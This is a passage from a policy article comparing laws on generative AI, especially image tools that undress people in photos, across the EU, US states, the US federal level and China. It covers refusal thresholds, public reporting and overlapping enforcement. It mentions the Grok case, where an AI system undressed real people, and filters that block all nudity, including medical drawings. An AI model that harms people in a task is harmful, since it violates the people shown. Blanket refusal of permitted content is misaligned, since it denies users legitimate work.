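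China also sets pass marks, which the EU has avoided. Under a 2024 technical standard for these assessments, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last figure limits false refusals, a rate Western developers rarely publish. But the standard was written largely for chatbots, and its first category of forbidden output is content that violates "core socialist values". The government can therefore use its power to block releases to protect itself as well as women in photographs, and a generator could pass partly because it refuses to draw satire of the country's leaders.

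| Law | Duty | Who checks | Are results public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on NCII and CSAM systems | Adequate safeguards, or no release | National authorities or the AI Office | No duty to publish tests | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Documentation and a training summary; evaluation if there is systemic risk | AI Office; outside evaluators under the code | The training summary is; most test results need not be | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
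| California's frontier law | A safety framework, a report on each model and notice of serious incidents | The state; no compulsory audit | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's training data law | A summary of datasets | No dedicated inspector | Yes | None set in the law itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's frontier law | A state office and the attorney general | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
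| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removal of reported NCII within 48 hours | Federal Trade Commission | No tests to publish | Civil penalties for platforms; prison for people who publish NCII |
| China's generative AI rules | Security assessment and registration before public release | The company or a hired assessor, then the regulator | Names of registered services, not test results | Warnings, suspension and fines under other laws |

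Companies can also make voluntary promises. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory could therefore refuse to let outsiders test its deepfake filters by saying that it didn't consider such testing appropriate.

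### Are the standards too vague?

The EU ban is deliberately vague in places. A fixed list of filters would soon be out of date, and a fixed pass mark could encourage companies to prepare for one test instead of making a safer product. The "state of the art" standard also gets stricter as the best companies improve. If competitors' filters miss 1% of undressing attempts, a developer whose filters miss half can't defend itself by saying it has filters.

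But this works only if regulators and developers know what the best companies achieve. OpenAI publishes failure rates for sexual content, while Google DeepMind and Microsoft publish too little to compare. Without comparable figures, a regulator can't easily show that a company has fallen behind, and a careful small developer can't tell whether it has done enough. The developer might then block every nude image, including medical drawings and paintings. The European Union's legislators tried to prevent this by protecting non-realistic art, medical uses and consensual images, but a company that fears a large fine may still block all nudity because that is the simplest filter.

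A minimum standard of evidence, such as a compulsory test with volunteers' photographs, would solve much of this without prescribing particular safeguards. The rule would set the method for measuring a filter's failure rate, while the acceptable rate could change as technology improves.

### Can small developers afford it?

Required testing is easier to justify for a photo editor than for every small AI product. Software that only crops pictures needs little testing, but a company that lets people alter strangers' bodies in photos has chosen to offer a risky feature. It can reduce the testing it must do by dropping that feature or by building on a hosted model with tested safeguards. If it uses a hosted model, it would still have to check the finished app, because its own settings might weaken the model's filters.

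The ban doesn't require a full audit, which many small companies couldn't afford. The amending law also gives small companies some help, including priority access to a planned regulatory sandbox run by the AI Office, where they can test certain systems under supervision. Lower maximum fines are less clearly beneficial. They protect an honest start-up from ruin after one mistake, but many undressing sites may also be small companies and get the same protection.

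### Overlapping laws

Several laws can apply to one image. After the Grok scandal, investigators opened cases against X under the DSA and EU data protection law, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. A similar case today could also involve the AI Act and national criminal law, plus Britain's Online Safety Act if British users were affected.

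Overlap is useful when each law applies to a different party. Criminal law can punish the person who made the image, while the DSA applies to the platform that spread it and the AI Act to the company whose editing software produced it. Companies can fairly complain when they must explain the same safeguards to several regulators in different formats. The amending law requires authorities to coordinate and to take earlier fines for the same conduct into account.

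For an AI system inside a very large platform, regulators are supposed to look first at the risk assessments and audits the platform already produces under the DSA. This saves work if the assessments are good, but X's left out Grok and would have been of little use to the AI Office. The AI Office can still investigate on its own, but officials may use information gathered under either the DSA or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X gave the Commission's DSA team an internal test that showed Grok undressing people, the AI Office would need X's permission to use it, or would have to obtain the evidence again under the AI Act.
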